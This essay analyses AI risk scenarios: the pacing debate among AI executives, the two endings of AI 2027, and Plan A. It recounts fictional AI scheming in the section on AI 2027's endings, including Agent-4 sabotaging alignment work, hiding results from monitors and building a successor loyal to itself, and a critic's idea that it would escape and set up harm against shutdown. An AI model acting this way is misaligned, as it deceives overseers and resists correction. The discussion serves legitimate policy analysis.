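Fear may still have made the race worse. It seems to have helped create two of the leading competitors, which might have recruited fewer talented people if they had offered only a good salary. Judging how much difference this made would require knowing how fast Google would have moved without them.

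### The September 2026 exchange on pacing

On 12 September 2026, Amodei, the head of one of the leading AI companies, called for all of them to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI systems had become much more useful for building their successors, which had sped up progress since about the summer. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents had acted as a swarm. It made Amodei fear that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

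Amodei proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them with employee-like access. He also proposed that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else. In an assurance game, evaluators are useful because a company no longer has to guess whether its rival is holding back. But a company can admit evaluators without slowing down, and Amodei said pacing "does not mean halting".

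He also explained that he hadn't supported a pause in 2023 because he thought researchers would have wasted the extra time. In his view, the systems of the time were too primitive for them to learn much about controlling dangerous ones. Unlike Blumenthal, he didn't say that a pause would never happen.

Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too, and Musk wrote, "Dario is right," according to The Times of Israel's *Tech bosses Sam Altman and Elon Musk back slowing AI development* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* quotes a longer statement in which Altman said that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" and that companies needn't wait for legislation. His position had changed greatly since his 2015 email, while Musk's had changed less. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry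 To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk also said research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. That would do little to reassure a rival, because a company can keep racing with models it hasn't released.

These men also had commercial reasons to say what they did. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and whoever is in front has the most to gain if everyone slows down together. David Sacks, who used to advise Trump on AI, accused Amodei of seeking rules that would hurt newer competitors. He told companies frightened of their own models to slow down by themselves and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He said they could face huge lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. In effect, Sacks was disputing the 0 in the table. If avoiding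 those lawsuits made holding back alone worth more than 1, a company should hold back whatever its rivals did.

Trump refused to slow AI development. He said "Whoever wins AI, wins" and called the companies' concerns "a hoax". Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary and the prize enormous would rather race alone than see both sides hold back, so he is in a prisoner's dilemma. Promises from China wouldn't change his mind, but evidence that the danger is real might. Yeni Şafak's *Trump rejects AI slowdown, says 'whoever wins AI wins'* reported that he acknowledged authorities "can put guardrails" on new technologies, so he wasn't against every restriction.

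China was no more welcoming. Its foreign ministry criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware'*, and the state newspaper *Global Times* described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold China back. Amodei had given them some grounds for suspicion by writing that coordinated pacing needn't sacrifice America's lead. Mutual restraint is worth less to the side it keeps in second place. If China's payoff from mutual restraint were 2 instead of 4, with the other numbers unchanged, China should race whatever America did.

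After describing both governments' reactions, the blogger Alberto wrote in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, "So I guess it ain't happening." That guess was reasonable in September, and it would also give any executives who shared it a reason to race.

Later events were more mixed. The White House set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, one of which was to send a team of six for four months. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements because nobody had forced OpenAI to sign them, but judged that they gave less access than Altman had promised. A competitor could see them as evidence for or against trusting OpenAI.

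Amodei went further in his November essay and proposed laws to limit how fast AI could improve itself. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he didn't want authoritarian states to build it first. He no longer accepted that the race had to continue at its present speed, but he still assumed somebody would finish it.

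## Two endings: the branching design of AI 2027

A scenario can keep a catastrophe from looking inevitable by showing that the same events could end differently. *AI 2027* does this at one branch point. The story follows a single track until October 2027, when a committee must decide what to do about an AI that may be working against its makers. Readers then choose between two continuations under the heading "Choose Your Ending." How much this makes catastrophe seem avoidable depends on who gets to decide and whether readers believe the better ending.

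### The evidence and the vote

The AI is called Agent-4, and by September 2027 it is better at AI research than any human. The AI Futures Project tells readers that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals aren't the ones OpenBrain tried to give it. It plans to design its successor to serve Agent-4 instead of the company. OpenBrain's staff don't know this, but they have some clues.

An older model, Agent-3, finds that Agent-4 gets better at some alignment research when random noise disturbs its workings. This suggests sabotage, because noise should make honest research worse but can disrupt the care that subtle sabotage requires. Probes that try to detect what an AI is thinking about also suggest that Agent-4 often thinks about deception and takeover, sometimes when its work gives it no reason to. OpenBrain's researchers have also built misaligned models on purpose and found that their methods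 can't reliably detect or fix the misalignment.

None of this proves that Agent-4 is scheming, because the probes also give false alarms. Suppose a committee member initially thinks there is a 30 percent chance that it is scheming, and that the probes would raise an alarm 80 percent of the time if it were and 20 percent if it weren't. The alarm should raise her estimate to about 63 percent. That is worrying, but it leaves enough doubt that someone who is more afraid of China could still favor continuing.

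The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and have Agent-3 help design something more transparent, even if it is less capable. OpenBrain's leaders hesitate because the Chinese company DeepCent is only two months behind. Then a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, the public turns on OpenBrain, and the White House sets up a committee of company and government representatives. The CEO suggests a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and closer monitoring while research continues at almost full speed, and the committee's ten members vote on it.

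### What happens after each vote

In the race ending, the committee lets OpenBrain carry on. The quick fixes don't work, and the company ignores the alignment team's memos, as it ignored earlier ones. Agent-4 builds Agent-5 with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. By December 2027, OpenBrain has an AI that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Its leaders argue to the President that they shouldn't stop while they are winning, and he nods.

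Over the next couple of years, the people who warned of disaster are mocked because none has happened. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs help their governments negotiate a peace that is really a bargain between the AIs. In 2030 their joint successor kills almost everyone. Creatures that are "to humans what corgis are to wolves" take our place, and robots spread through the solar system.

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. OpenBrain locks the shared memory that half a million copies of Agent-4 had been using to communicate, so the copies have to write to one another in English. It also brings in several dozen outside researchers, who isolate frozen copies of Agent-4 from different weeks and ask each one the same questions. The copies contradict one another. The researchers work out that Agent-4 had mostly solved the problem of reading an AI's mind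 and was hiding the answer so that it could control the next AI. They now have enough evidence to shut it down.

Agent-4's replacement, Safer-1, thinks in English. It is still misaligned, but people can follow its reasoning, so it can't plot much without somebody noticing. It is also less useful, speeding up AI research 20 times where Agent-4 managed 70. Even in the "Slowdown" ending, then, OpenBrain would do a year's ordinary algorithmic research in about 18 days, compared with about 5 with Agent-4.

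That leaves OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent shrinking. In November the President uses emergency powers to shut down the most advanced projects of the five American companies trailing OpenBrain and has them sell it most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent. The AIs later drive the negotiation of a treaty with China. By the end, as Jessica Dai summarises on Reboot, China's Communist Party has given in to pro-democracy protests, and the United States controls a world government. People set off to settle the solar system, and a new age begins that is "unimaginably amazing in almost every way".

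### A best guess at muddling through

The AI Futures Project wrote the race ending first, as its best guess at what would happen next, and says it wasn't trying to reach any particular ending. It then wrote the slowdown ending to "depict a more hopeful way things could end". This second ending describes the most likely way for humans to keep control, assuming that they do. The project could describe that path without expecting it to happen.

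Kokotajlo and his colleagues also warn readers, just before the branch, that the slowdown ending isn't a recommendation. They think the committee is right to slow down, but they don't endorse many of the choices in either ending. At the bottom of the page, they call the slowdown their best guess about how humanity could "successfully muddle through". They write that it would take luck and "virtuous people winning power struggles".

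They also wanted to put pressure on optimists. In the same reminder, they remark that many people, most notably at Anthropic and OpenAI, seem to be aiming for something like the slowdown ending. They would love to see those companies write ten pages on what they expect to happen instead. Read this way, the ending shows how much has to go right for the companies' apparent plan to work.

### What a second ending gives the reader

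The slowdown ending shows that a catastrophe can be avoided even after things have gone badly wrong. That should raise response efficacy, but it should raise self-efficacy much less, because the action is a vote by ten people in which the reader has no part.

The hypothetical reader in the discussion of Witte's model rated threat at 6.5 on average, response efficacy at 3 and self-efficacy at 2, on scales that stop at 7. Suppose the slowdown ending raises her response efficacy to 5. Her average efficacy rises from 2.5 to 3.5, 3 points below her threat rating. The second ending might also make extinction seem less likely to her. If her rating of how exposed she is fell from 6 to 5, the gap would narrow to 2.5. Even if she became completely convinced that slowing down works, her average efficacy would be only 4.5. If her response efficacy stayed at 5, her self-efficacy would have to reach 8,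 above the top of the scale, for her average efficacy to match the original threat rating of 6.5.

Some readers would have higher efficacy scores. An engineer at an AI company might rate her self-efficacy at 6, because the plot depends on an insider who leaks a memo. Her efficacy would then average 5.5, only a point below the threat score. Bigsby and Albarracín's meta-analysis is also encouraging, because it found that response efficacy mattered much more than self-efficacy. But most of the messages it covered recommended things that ordinary people can do, whereas ordinary people can't vote on OpenBrain's oversight committee.

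The public does have some influence. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes to slow down partly because of immense public pressure. But the backlash begins before the two endings split, so it happens in both, and in the race ending it fails to bring about a slowdown. After the vote to slow down, the public plays little part in the story. People remain angry but don't agree on what they want, and Congress passes a few payments for workers who have lost their jobs.

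Saffron Huang complained on Reboot that "these two random people" who change sides determine the fate of the universe. The close vote has some merit, though, because outside pressure matters most when a vote is close. Suppose slowing down requires at least six votes, and each of the ten members independently has a 50 percent chance of voting for it. The chance that the committee slows down is then about 38 percent. If protests raise each member's chance to 60 percent, the committee's chance rises to 63 percent. If protests had instead raised each member's chance from 20 percent to 30, the committee's chance would have risen only from under 1 percent to about 5 percent. The story could have made more of this by following a protester, or a legislator who persuades one of the ten to change sides.

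The branch also comes late, in October 2027. Everything before it happens in both endings, including the race with China, the theft of OpenBrain's model and the training that leaves Agent-4 misaligned. A reader could easily conclude that all of this is fixed and that humanity gets one chance, in a closed meeting, when AIs already outperform the best human researchers. That meeting was two and a half years away when the scenario came out, so a reader who wanted to know what to do in the meantime would have needed an earlier branch.

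### Harms on the slowdown ending

Max Harms of MIRI thinks the race ending is the only realistic one. He says that the slowdown ending contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles" and that readers should understand it as an exercise in hope.

Harms's most entertaining objection is that Agent-4 would have read *AI 2027*. It would know that an oversight committee might shut it down, so it would copy itself out of OpenBrain's data centres and arrange for something bad to happen if anyone turned it off. In the story, Agent-4 stays because OpenBrain will let it design the next AI as long as it looks trustworthy. Either plan could make sense. Escaping risks discovery, as Harms admits, but if Agent-4 stays, humans can still shut it down.

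Another critic objected that an AI this clever should have been able to stop the committee from restricting it. One of the scenario's authors called this a good objection and suggested that Agent-4 might be brilliant at AI research but poor at corporate politics, or that the committee might act before Agent-4 heard of the decision. The author added that the race ending already depicts an Agent-4 that gets its way through politics. That's a reasonable answer, but the hopeful ending then depends on the AI having a convenient weakness. The AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario about competing AIs departs from the shutdown of Agent-4.

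Harms also expects Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to treat a misaligned AI like an unruly subordinate and ask for better oversight, when the problem calls for a fundamentally different kind of mind. He thinks that if one country stopped and went back to an older model, the other would overtake it. If both paused, he thinks people who wanted to go faster would take the models to other countries and start again there. Only a global moratorium seems to him likely to work, but he thinks it would be extremely hard to achieve, and he expects both governments to cheat in any case.

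He likes the idea of making AIs reason in English and not training that reasoning to look nice. But he also worries that if developers keep selecting whichever AI seems safest, they may end up with one that is good at seeming safe. Reading its reasoning would then falsely reassure them.

These are strong objections to the story but much weaker reasons to give up hope. The objection about rival countries seems to me the hardest to answer.

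The slowdown ending is one of many routes to survival, so even if it is unlikely, survival may not be. Harms thinks there is a decent chance that transformative AI is decades away. He thinks humanity will probably be fine if it reaches 2050 without handing the planet over to AI or causing some other huge disaster, and he wants people to push hard for that. His hopeful branch leaves the main story years before October 2027, because in it nobody has built Agent-4 by then.

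### The ending they couldn't make realistic

Soon after *AI 2027* came out, a reader asked online for another good ending, based on actions the team would recommend. One author replied that they had tried to write something much closer to that. In that version, both the American and the Chinese projects stop when they find clear evidence of misalignment. The two countries sign a treaty to pause AI smarter than humans, and enforce it by controlling computing power. Researchers then take one to twenty years, or longer, to solve alignment. Finally, a large share of humanity gets some say in what the AI should value, perhaps by giving each person a portion of the resources of space to bargain with.

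"Unfortunately, it was hard to write this out in a way that felt realistic," the author wrote about the course they wanted events to take. They could write a believable story in which everyone dies and a fairly believable one in which a few insiders muddle through, but they struggled to do the same for the outcome they preferred. This is discouraging for anyone inclined to fatalism, because it comes from people who know the subject so well.

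The reader reasonably replied that big changes in strategy and attitude always sound unrealistic beforehand, even when they later happen. Someone who predicted that European countries would accept the independence of their colonies, or that a Soviet leader would let the republics leave, "would be laughed out of the room". The method behind *AI 2027* makes such changes seem even less realistic, because a writer who always picks the most likely next step will rarely pick a government reversing its policy. A treaty can feel wrong in a story and still be quite possible. But many other things that feel wrong in a story never happen, so the reply shows only that the feeling is a poor guide.

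The AI Futures Project did eventually publish a course it recommends, its proposal of July 2026 to delay superintelligence.

### Saved by whom?

Huang called the slowdown ending "the yay scenario", but the introduction to a 2026 podcast interview with Kokotajlo summed up *AI 2027* as ending in "human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power caused by superintelligent AI". If that summary is right, both endings are bad, because even the slowdown ending leaves people living under an oligarchy.

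The story gives some support to this reading. After the takeover of the smaller companies, a handful of executives and officials control half of the world's AI computing power, and a few of them fantasise about ruling the world. They could secretly instruct the AIs to be loyal to them, and each generation of AI could pass that loyalty on to the next. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, but an army of robots would obey the order. The team adds that a power grab is "far from inevitable", because anyone who can make an AI obey a particular person can very likely make it obey the law. In this ending, though, everyone else has to trust the people in charge to make the AIs obey the law.

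The concentration of power also helps make the slowdown possible. With five American rivals close behind, a company that stopped to rebuild its AI would probably lose its lead. The President solves this problem by closing the rivals' projects. Someone who objects to the oligarchy needs another way to stop the rivals from racing, such as inspections that let each company check on the others. Inspections are harder to arrange than an order from the White House, but they wouldn't leave one project with half the world's computing power.

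An oligarchy is still better than extinction for almost everyone, and people who are alive can try to change their government. They couldn't if the outcome were "irreversible," but that word comes from the podcast's summary, and the story's last paragraph is celebratory. A reader who finds the ending sinister will get less comfort from it than Huang assumed.

### Whether an unlikely hope is honest

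The AI Futures Project says its goal is predictive accuracy, so it is a little odd that it built one of its two endings to be hopeful. Harms doesn't object to exercises in hope as long as the writer labels them. He thinks it is generally virtuous to tell the truth when making predictions, and the race ending seems far truer to him. But he also thinks it is very important not to assume that people must race or that they can't make binding agreements.

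Kokotajlo and his colleagues said that the slowdown ending makes optimistic technical assumptions and that they don't recommend it. But AI 2027 doesn't give odds for the choice that separates the two endings, and presenting them side by side can make them look equally likely.

Suppose a writer gives her hopeful ending a 10 percent chance. If she leaves it out, readers may put the chance at 0, and if she prints it beside the catastrophic ending without comment, they may put it at 50 percent. Leaving it out produces the smaller error in their estimate, but readers who think a good outcome is impossible have no reason to act, while those who think it has a 50 percent chance will at least try, although they may be too relaxed. The writer can avoid both errors by stating her estimate.

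Even then, the pair of endings would make slowing down look like a sure thing. The committee slows down and humanity survives, or it doesn't and humanity dies. Suppose instead that the committee has a 40 percent chance of voting to slow down, that humans would then have a 30 percent chance of keeping control, and that they would have a 5 percent chance if OpenBrain carried on. There are four possible outcomes:

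| Committee's vote | Humans keep control | Humans lose control |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 12% | 28% |
| Carry on | 3% | 57% |

*AI 2027* tells the stories in the top left and the bottom right. On these invented numbers, slowing down and still losing control is more than twice as likely as the hopeful ending. Slowing down is still worth it, because it makes survival six times as likely. But an official who had learned from the story that a single vote to slow down is enough to prevent catastrophe might stop paying attention after casting it.

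The team could have fixed this with a third ending, in which the committee does the right thing and it isn't enough. That ending would have reflected the odds more accurately, and it would probably have been even more depressing to read. It could also have shown what else people would need to do after the vote.

### Which ending people take away

A second ending can help only the people who read it. Suppose 60 percent of those who reach the branch choose the race ending first, and half of each group stops after one ending. Then 30 percent would see only the catastrophe, 20 percent only the rescue, and 50 percent both. Page-visit records would show the real figures, but not what readers remembered a month later.

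People who hear about *AI 2027* second-hand depend on what others pass on. Axios introduced it in 2026 as a report "predicting dire outcomes from AI development". Harms, annoyed that other coverage was burying the most important point, began his review by saying the authors saw a strong chance that all humans would be effectively dead within six years. El Louadi's paper left out the slowdown ending, and the podcast introduction described it as a second disaster. These few accounts are weak evidence of what a million visitors took away, and Huang and Dai discussed both endings, but many people may know *AI 2027* only as the scenario in which everyone dies.

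Reading both endings might also change how likely each one seems. People in John Carroll's election experiment thought a result more likely after imagining it, so someone who reads the slowdown ending after the race ending might come to think survival more likely. But Carroll asked each person to imagine only one result, so his experiment can't show whether the second story would cancel out the effect of the first.

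### Ten endings

Huang also complained that the endings flatten the future into "very extreme binaries", in which either everyone dies or humanity goes to the stars. *The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, avoids this by presenting five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI research speeds itself up or levels off, and in whether one dominant actor or many competing ones develop the most advanced AI.

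In the "Plateau" scenario, AI companies run short of good training data, and investors lose interest. In early 2027 the leading company gambles on a final training run with five times more computing power than any public model has used. In one ending the gamble fails, share prices fall and start-ups close. People keep their useful, modest AI tools and have time to get used to them, and by 2029 AI is an ordinary tool.

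In the other ending, the gamble succeeds. Within months a rival releases a similar model that anyone can download, with safeguards against misuse. Campaigners call for regulation, but governments have come to rely on free models and do nothing. In December 2027 a research group breaks the safeguards. Criminals use the model to attack shops, delivery networks and local governments, and nobody can recall it because copies are all over the internet. Governments eventually ban the open publication of very large models. The world becomes poorer and more suspicious, but humanity survives.

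*AI 2027* doesn't include outcomes like these. CFG wants officials to use the scenarios to test whether a policy holds up across several futures, and these outcomes suit that purpose. Suppose a government could spend €1 billion on protecting small firms from hackers, and this would prevent €8 billion of damage if the second ending happened. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of that ending is more than one in eight, so the government can act without first settling whether AI will level off.

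*AI 2027* shows better than "Plateau" that decisions matter, because its story branches on a vote. "Plateau" branches on whether a training run works. Its happier ending comes from a technical disappointment, so a reader might learn from it only to hope that AI stalls. In its unhappier ending, governments decide not to regulate the free models, but the story doesn't branch there to show what would have happened if they had listened to the campaigners.

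Writing several scenarios doesn't remove the framing of inevitability either. CFG tells its readers that "there is no business-as-usual scenario" and that even today's AI will change work and culture. That may well be true, but it applies to all ten endings, so a reader who dislikes the change will find none in which people decide against it.

A set of scenarios is also harder to prove wrong. The faster progress that Amodei described in September 2026 doesn't fit a plateau, but only one of the five scenarios depends on one. A set is useful to a planner, who wants to be ready for whatever comes, but less useful to someone like Kokotajlo, who writes down dates so that other people can check whether he was right. Since CFG writes for policymakers, an ordinary reader could finish all ten endings and still not know how she could make one of them more likely.

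## Scenarios that depict a recommended course

On 9 July 2026 the AI Futures Project, which had published *AI 2027*, released *AI 2040*, a scenario about what it thinks people should do. In *AI 2040*, which most people call Plan A, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and inspect each other's data centres, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Six people wrote it, led by Thomas Larsen, and four of them had worked on *AI 2027*.

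Plan A recommends a course of action and predicts what would follow from it. Larsen and his co-authors don't expect governments to adopt the plan, but they claim that if governments did, events would go roughly as the story describes. *AI 2027* instead followed what its writers thought most likely, and offered its slowdown ending only as a way to muddle through.

### A wise America and a believable China

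Scott Alexander, who rewrote some sections, explained on Astral Codex Ten that the plot assumes America makes only good choices. Everyone else behaves naturally, which includes trying to thwart America whenever that benefits them.

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) tells the story year by year. In 2027 Congress passes a transparency law that changes little, and in 2028 AI dominates the presidential election. In 2029 the president declares that "this mad race toward superintelligence must end" and proposes a deal, which China accepts. All new training stops for a while, then resumes in public under shared rules. By 2035 AI systems match the best human experts in every field, and the governments pause again while researchers work out how to make smarter systems trustworthy. In 2040 regulators start to relax their controls.

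The same team had tried to write a treaty into *AI 2027* but couldn't make it feel realistic. This scenario assumes that America acts wisely, so the team only had to make China's agreement believable. In the scenario, China shares America's worries about losing control and about social upheaval. It is also losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position. Under Plan A, companies in many countries do catch up with the leaders.

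In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz reports critics' objection that China would agree to equality but never to American superiority, while America would insist on staying ahead. He concedes that if this is right, there may be no deal that both countries would sign, but he points out that many agreements looked impossible until they were signed.

Because of the rule, the story also leaves out how a government comes to choose well, which is the part where most readers could play a role. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement noticed this gap. The commenter thought that politicians see AI and China as separate issues, and that Plan A assumes they will have connected the two by 2028. The commenter also asked why a government frightened enough to make a deal with China wouldn't simply take over the AI companies. The 2028 election does give American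 voters some influence, but the story would have been more useful to them if it had shown how they used it, instead of just having a wise candidate win.

### From plot to policy

Larsen and his co-authors wrote their scenario partly to test their own proposal. They think most AI policies prove unworkable when somebody tries to write a detailed, plausible account of how they succeed, and they call this test "scenario scrutiny". In a draft, the two countries agreed to pause before anyone had built the technology to check that the other side had paused. The test exposed this mistake, so they added a crash programme to develop the technology. The exercise also changed their real policy priorities.

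More than a dozen supplements explain how the steps in the plot could work as policies. The table lists some of these policies and who would have to carry them out.

| Step in the story | Policy | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Each country learns where the other's AI chips are | Companies declare large purchases and sales, and foreign inspectors check them | Governments, chip makers, data centre owners |
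| Neither country can secretly train a more powerful AI | Devices in data centres show whether anyone is training a new system | Governments, hardware engineers |
| Other companies catch up | AI companies publish almost all their research | Legislators, AI companies |
| Neither country gains by breaking the deal | Each builds new data centres within the other's reach: China's in Canada, America's in Mongolia | Governments |
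| People who lose their jobs have an income | Fees on computing power and robots pay for a dividend | Legislators |

According to Hamamoto, declarations start with companies that have bought about $100 million worth of chips, and within a year cover every company with more than about $18 million worth. About 1 percent of sales remain untraced. Inspectors find half of the missing chips with the help of satellite images, and governments offer cash and an amnesty for the rest.

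Such details make the plan easier to criticise, because an expert can say that a threshold is too high or that smugglers would evade the satellites. They may also make the plan seem more likely to work than it is. The forecasters in Tversky and Kahneman's study rated a break in diplomatic relations as more likely when the question included a reason for it, and Plan A gives a reason for every step towards the treaty. Critics said that detail made the catastrophe in *AI 2027* too convincing, and it could do the same for the successful outcome in Plan A.

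### How likely the plan is

One supplement compares Plan A with other courses. Eli Lifland estimated how each would turn out if a government tried it from early 2029, and five of the authors estimated how likely each is to happen. Hamamoto gives these figures.

| Course | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Authors' odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A: verified slowdown | 72% | 3–15% |
| Plan B: sabotage China's projects | 50% | 8–15% |
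| Plan C+: regulate at home, without a deal | 45% | 8–25% |
| Plan C: the leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 40% | 10–20% |
| Plan D: race | 25% | 25–50% |

Lifland isn't at all confident in the exact numbers, but he is confident that Plan A is much better than the others in the table. (A further option, Plan S, would shut down frontier AI development indefinitely.)

The first column is encouraging for response efficacy, even though the figures are a pessimist's, because Plan A nearly triples humanity's chances compared with a race. The second column is discouraging. The authors' odds are slightly higher, at 5 to 20 percent, in a late-July interview with Kokotajlo that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) presented for the *80,000 Hours Podcast*. That range covers Plan A "or something like it", which may explain the difference. Kokotajlo also gave about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe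 even if governments adopt the plan. Asked whether people would solve the problems of AI safety in time, he said that, all things considered, they wouldn't.

He isn't a fatalist, because he thinks adopting the plan would make an enormous difference. Based on the table, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A would raise the chance of avoiding a takeover by 0.47 points, while moving it to domestic regulation would add only 0.20. But domestic regulation needs only one government, so it may be easier to achieve. A campaigner who could add more than 2.35 points to the odds of domestic regulation for every point she could add to Plan A would reduce the risk of takeover more by working for regulation. Kokotajlo himself has moved toward domestic regulation. He told Rodriguez that America should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it.

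There is also less time than the story allows. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project said it looked as though the intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, would happen in 2027 after all. The president in Plan A doesn't propose the deal until 2029.

### What the plan gives a reader to do

Most of the people who act in Plan A are officials or executives. For everyone else, Kokotajlo's suggestions in the interview are more useful than the story. Engineers can build the devices that would verify a deal, and he thinks AI companies should set up divisions for this. People in policy can work on tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers, or requiring companies to use 80 percent of their computing power to serve customers, leaving 20 percent for research. A hardware engineer who reads this could gain a good deal of self-efficacy, but a nurse or a retired teacher would gain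 much less, except as a voter.

Readers outside America and China have an even smaller part. Hamamoto, who is Japanese, searched the 90-page PDF and found Japan mentioned only once, in a group of countries that press for a deal in Plan C. In 2035 each American adult receives about $1 million from the dividend, while people elsewhere receive an average of $9,000. The document describes this as a concession to political reality rather than a fair division, but it gives somebody in Kenya little reason to join the campaign.

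The happy outcome might also frighten people, and readers who dislike it may not care how safely it is reached. In this scenario, fewer than a fifth of Americans have paid work by the late 2030s. Messages about losing jobs were the most compelling in Trippenbach and colleagues' test of warnings about AI. The dividend would more than cover everyone's material needs, but Kokotajlo expects the social changes to be "bewildering and scary".

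Axios summarised the scenario as saying that people can slow superintelligence down but can't stave it off. That fits the title, which gives the year superintelligence arrives, but it makes the scenario sound more fatalistic than it is. Plan A allows the pause to continue indefinitely if nobody has learned how to make superintelligence safe by 2040. It prefers not to rely on a permanent halt because it expects any deal to break down eventually. Alexander mentions the Iran nuclear deal, which barely lasted two years. Hidden chips could also allow a cheating government to catch up after a decade or so, and better technology would eventually let small groups train dangerous systems.

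These are all reasons to think a halt would be hard to maintain, but people could make it easier by writing a stronger treaty or finding more of the chips. On LessWrong, Kokotajlo told readers of the AI Futures Project's post that Plan S was a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A". But he had written it in less detail and ended it without a definite outcome. Someone who wants the world to do without superintelligence therefore has a much less developed scenario to imagine than someone willing to accept it in 2040.

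### Recommending what people may ignore

Kokotajlo told Axios that it is good to recommend "what would actually be good", even to an audience that probably won't listen. A forecaster can defend this as honest. If he recommended only what he expected politicians to accept, they wouldn't learn what he thought the situation required, and he might be wrong about what they would accept.

He also thinks the audience will change. tportal's *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*, a Croatian article that draws on the *Washington Post*, quotes him as saying that an American president will at some point panic about AI. He hopes that people will already be discussing ideas like Plan A by then. On this view, the plan's low odds in an ordinary year matter less, because he is preparing for an unusual one. Mowshowitz uses Covid as an example of how quickly governments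 can adopt policies that had seemed impossible. In January 2020, hardly anyone would have predicted that governments would soon order people to stay at home and hand out trillions in cash.

The defence is weaker as an answer to despair. A reader who hears that the best plan has perhaps a one in ten chance, and that it must wait until a president panics, still has to decide what to do this year. Kokotajlo wasn't trying to solve that problem. When a columnist at Semafor asked whether optimism would sell AI safety better than fear, he answered that the goal was careful analysis, not persuasion. He expected to annoy people with "clumsy framing" and hoped that someone savvier would turn the ideas into an inspiring plan.

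### How people received it

The warmest responses came mostly from people who already worried about superintelligence. Nate Soares of MIRI called the scenario the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen, although he doubted that it would work as written. He thought an attempt might produce evidence alarming enough to convince leaders to shut development down. Boaz Barak of OpenAI liked the idea of more open safety research. The LessWrong review *Plan A by AI 2040* largely endorsed the advice and described the narrative as halfway between science fiction and a proposed treaty.

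The journalist Timothy B. Lee found the whole scenario so implausible that he wasn't sure where to start, because he doesn't believe superintelligence would be nearly omnipotent. In Witte's model, he would be at the first step, where people who don't take a threat seriously have no interest in the remedy. The Semafor columnist took the report more seriously but still thought it read a bit like a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics and greed. Kyle Corbitt found the technology roughly plausible but the politics naive, since he couldn't imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in their country.

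Marius Hobbhahn, who researches AI safety, at first thought the plan was unrealistic because too many unlikely things had to go right. He then decided that it was a good plan for a very hard problem. These conclusions could both be true, since a plan with a 10 percent chance of success can be the best one available.

The team feared that its account of how countries might auction off galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington, so it moved that account from the main text to an epilogue and a supplement. The remaining text is still strange, but *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026) describes Plan A as basically an arms control deal, "an old and simple idea". An official who would never finish the scenario could quickly understand that description.

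People who want AI to develop quickly objected to slowing down at all. Maxwell Tabarrok asked what a pause in 2023 could have taught anyone about the safety of Claude Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model of 2026. Amodei had given much the same reason for not supporting a pause that year. Larsen replied that under Plan A, development would continue quickly until AI was as capable as top human experts, and the long pause would come only then, when researchers would have something relevant to study. Tabarrok wasn't satisfied, and pointed out that the plan's first principle is "Buy Time". I think Larsen has the stronger argument, because the objection to pausing too early doesn't apply to a pause once AI is capable enough for the danger to become acute.

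Ramez Naam accepted that Plan A was meant to prevent authoritarianism but thought its restrictions would produce it. Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compared the rules for chips with those for Xanax. Xanax manufacturers and pharmacies have to register and submit to inspections, yet a month's supply costs only $14. The comparison is a good answer about chips, but it doesn't cover the rest of Plan A, in which companies must publish their research and governments cap economic growth at one doubling a year.

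Séb Krier of Google DeepMind favored muddling through by trial and error, and complained that Plan A left too little room for it. The team replied in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that he had seriously misrepresented the proposal.

Vitalik Buterin noticed that the two sides were imagining different technologies. He would side with the critics if he were confident that AI was a normal technology, and be closer to Plan A if he were confident that superintelligence was coming in 2030. Since he is confident of neither, he suggested that both sides agree now on events that would make everyone more open to a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25 percent. Sceptics could agree to this because they expect those events never to happen. Mowshowitz liked the idea in theory but wondered who would make such an agreement and why anyone would keep it.

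### Signs of hope

W. F. Twyman felt what he calls "existential dread" after reading *AI 2027*. In *The Good News*, he describes his relief at finding Plan A, with its promise of abundance for his children and grandchildren. He at first seems to be exactly the kind of reader Plan A may have been written for.

But his mood had begun to lift some months earlier, when he noticed that the team had moved its forecast of artificial general intelligence beyond 2030. He wrote that the forecast had changed and the great moment was now 2040. He understood that the good future depended on wise choices by leaders, but some of his comfort came from the later date, which is possible in the story only because governments make a deal. Hope based on that mistake could make people complacent, as good news about emissions did in Hornsey and Fielding's experiment. A title such as *2030, Unless We Stop It* would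 have been harder to misread.

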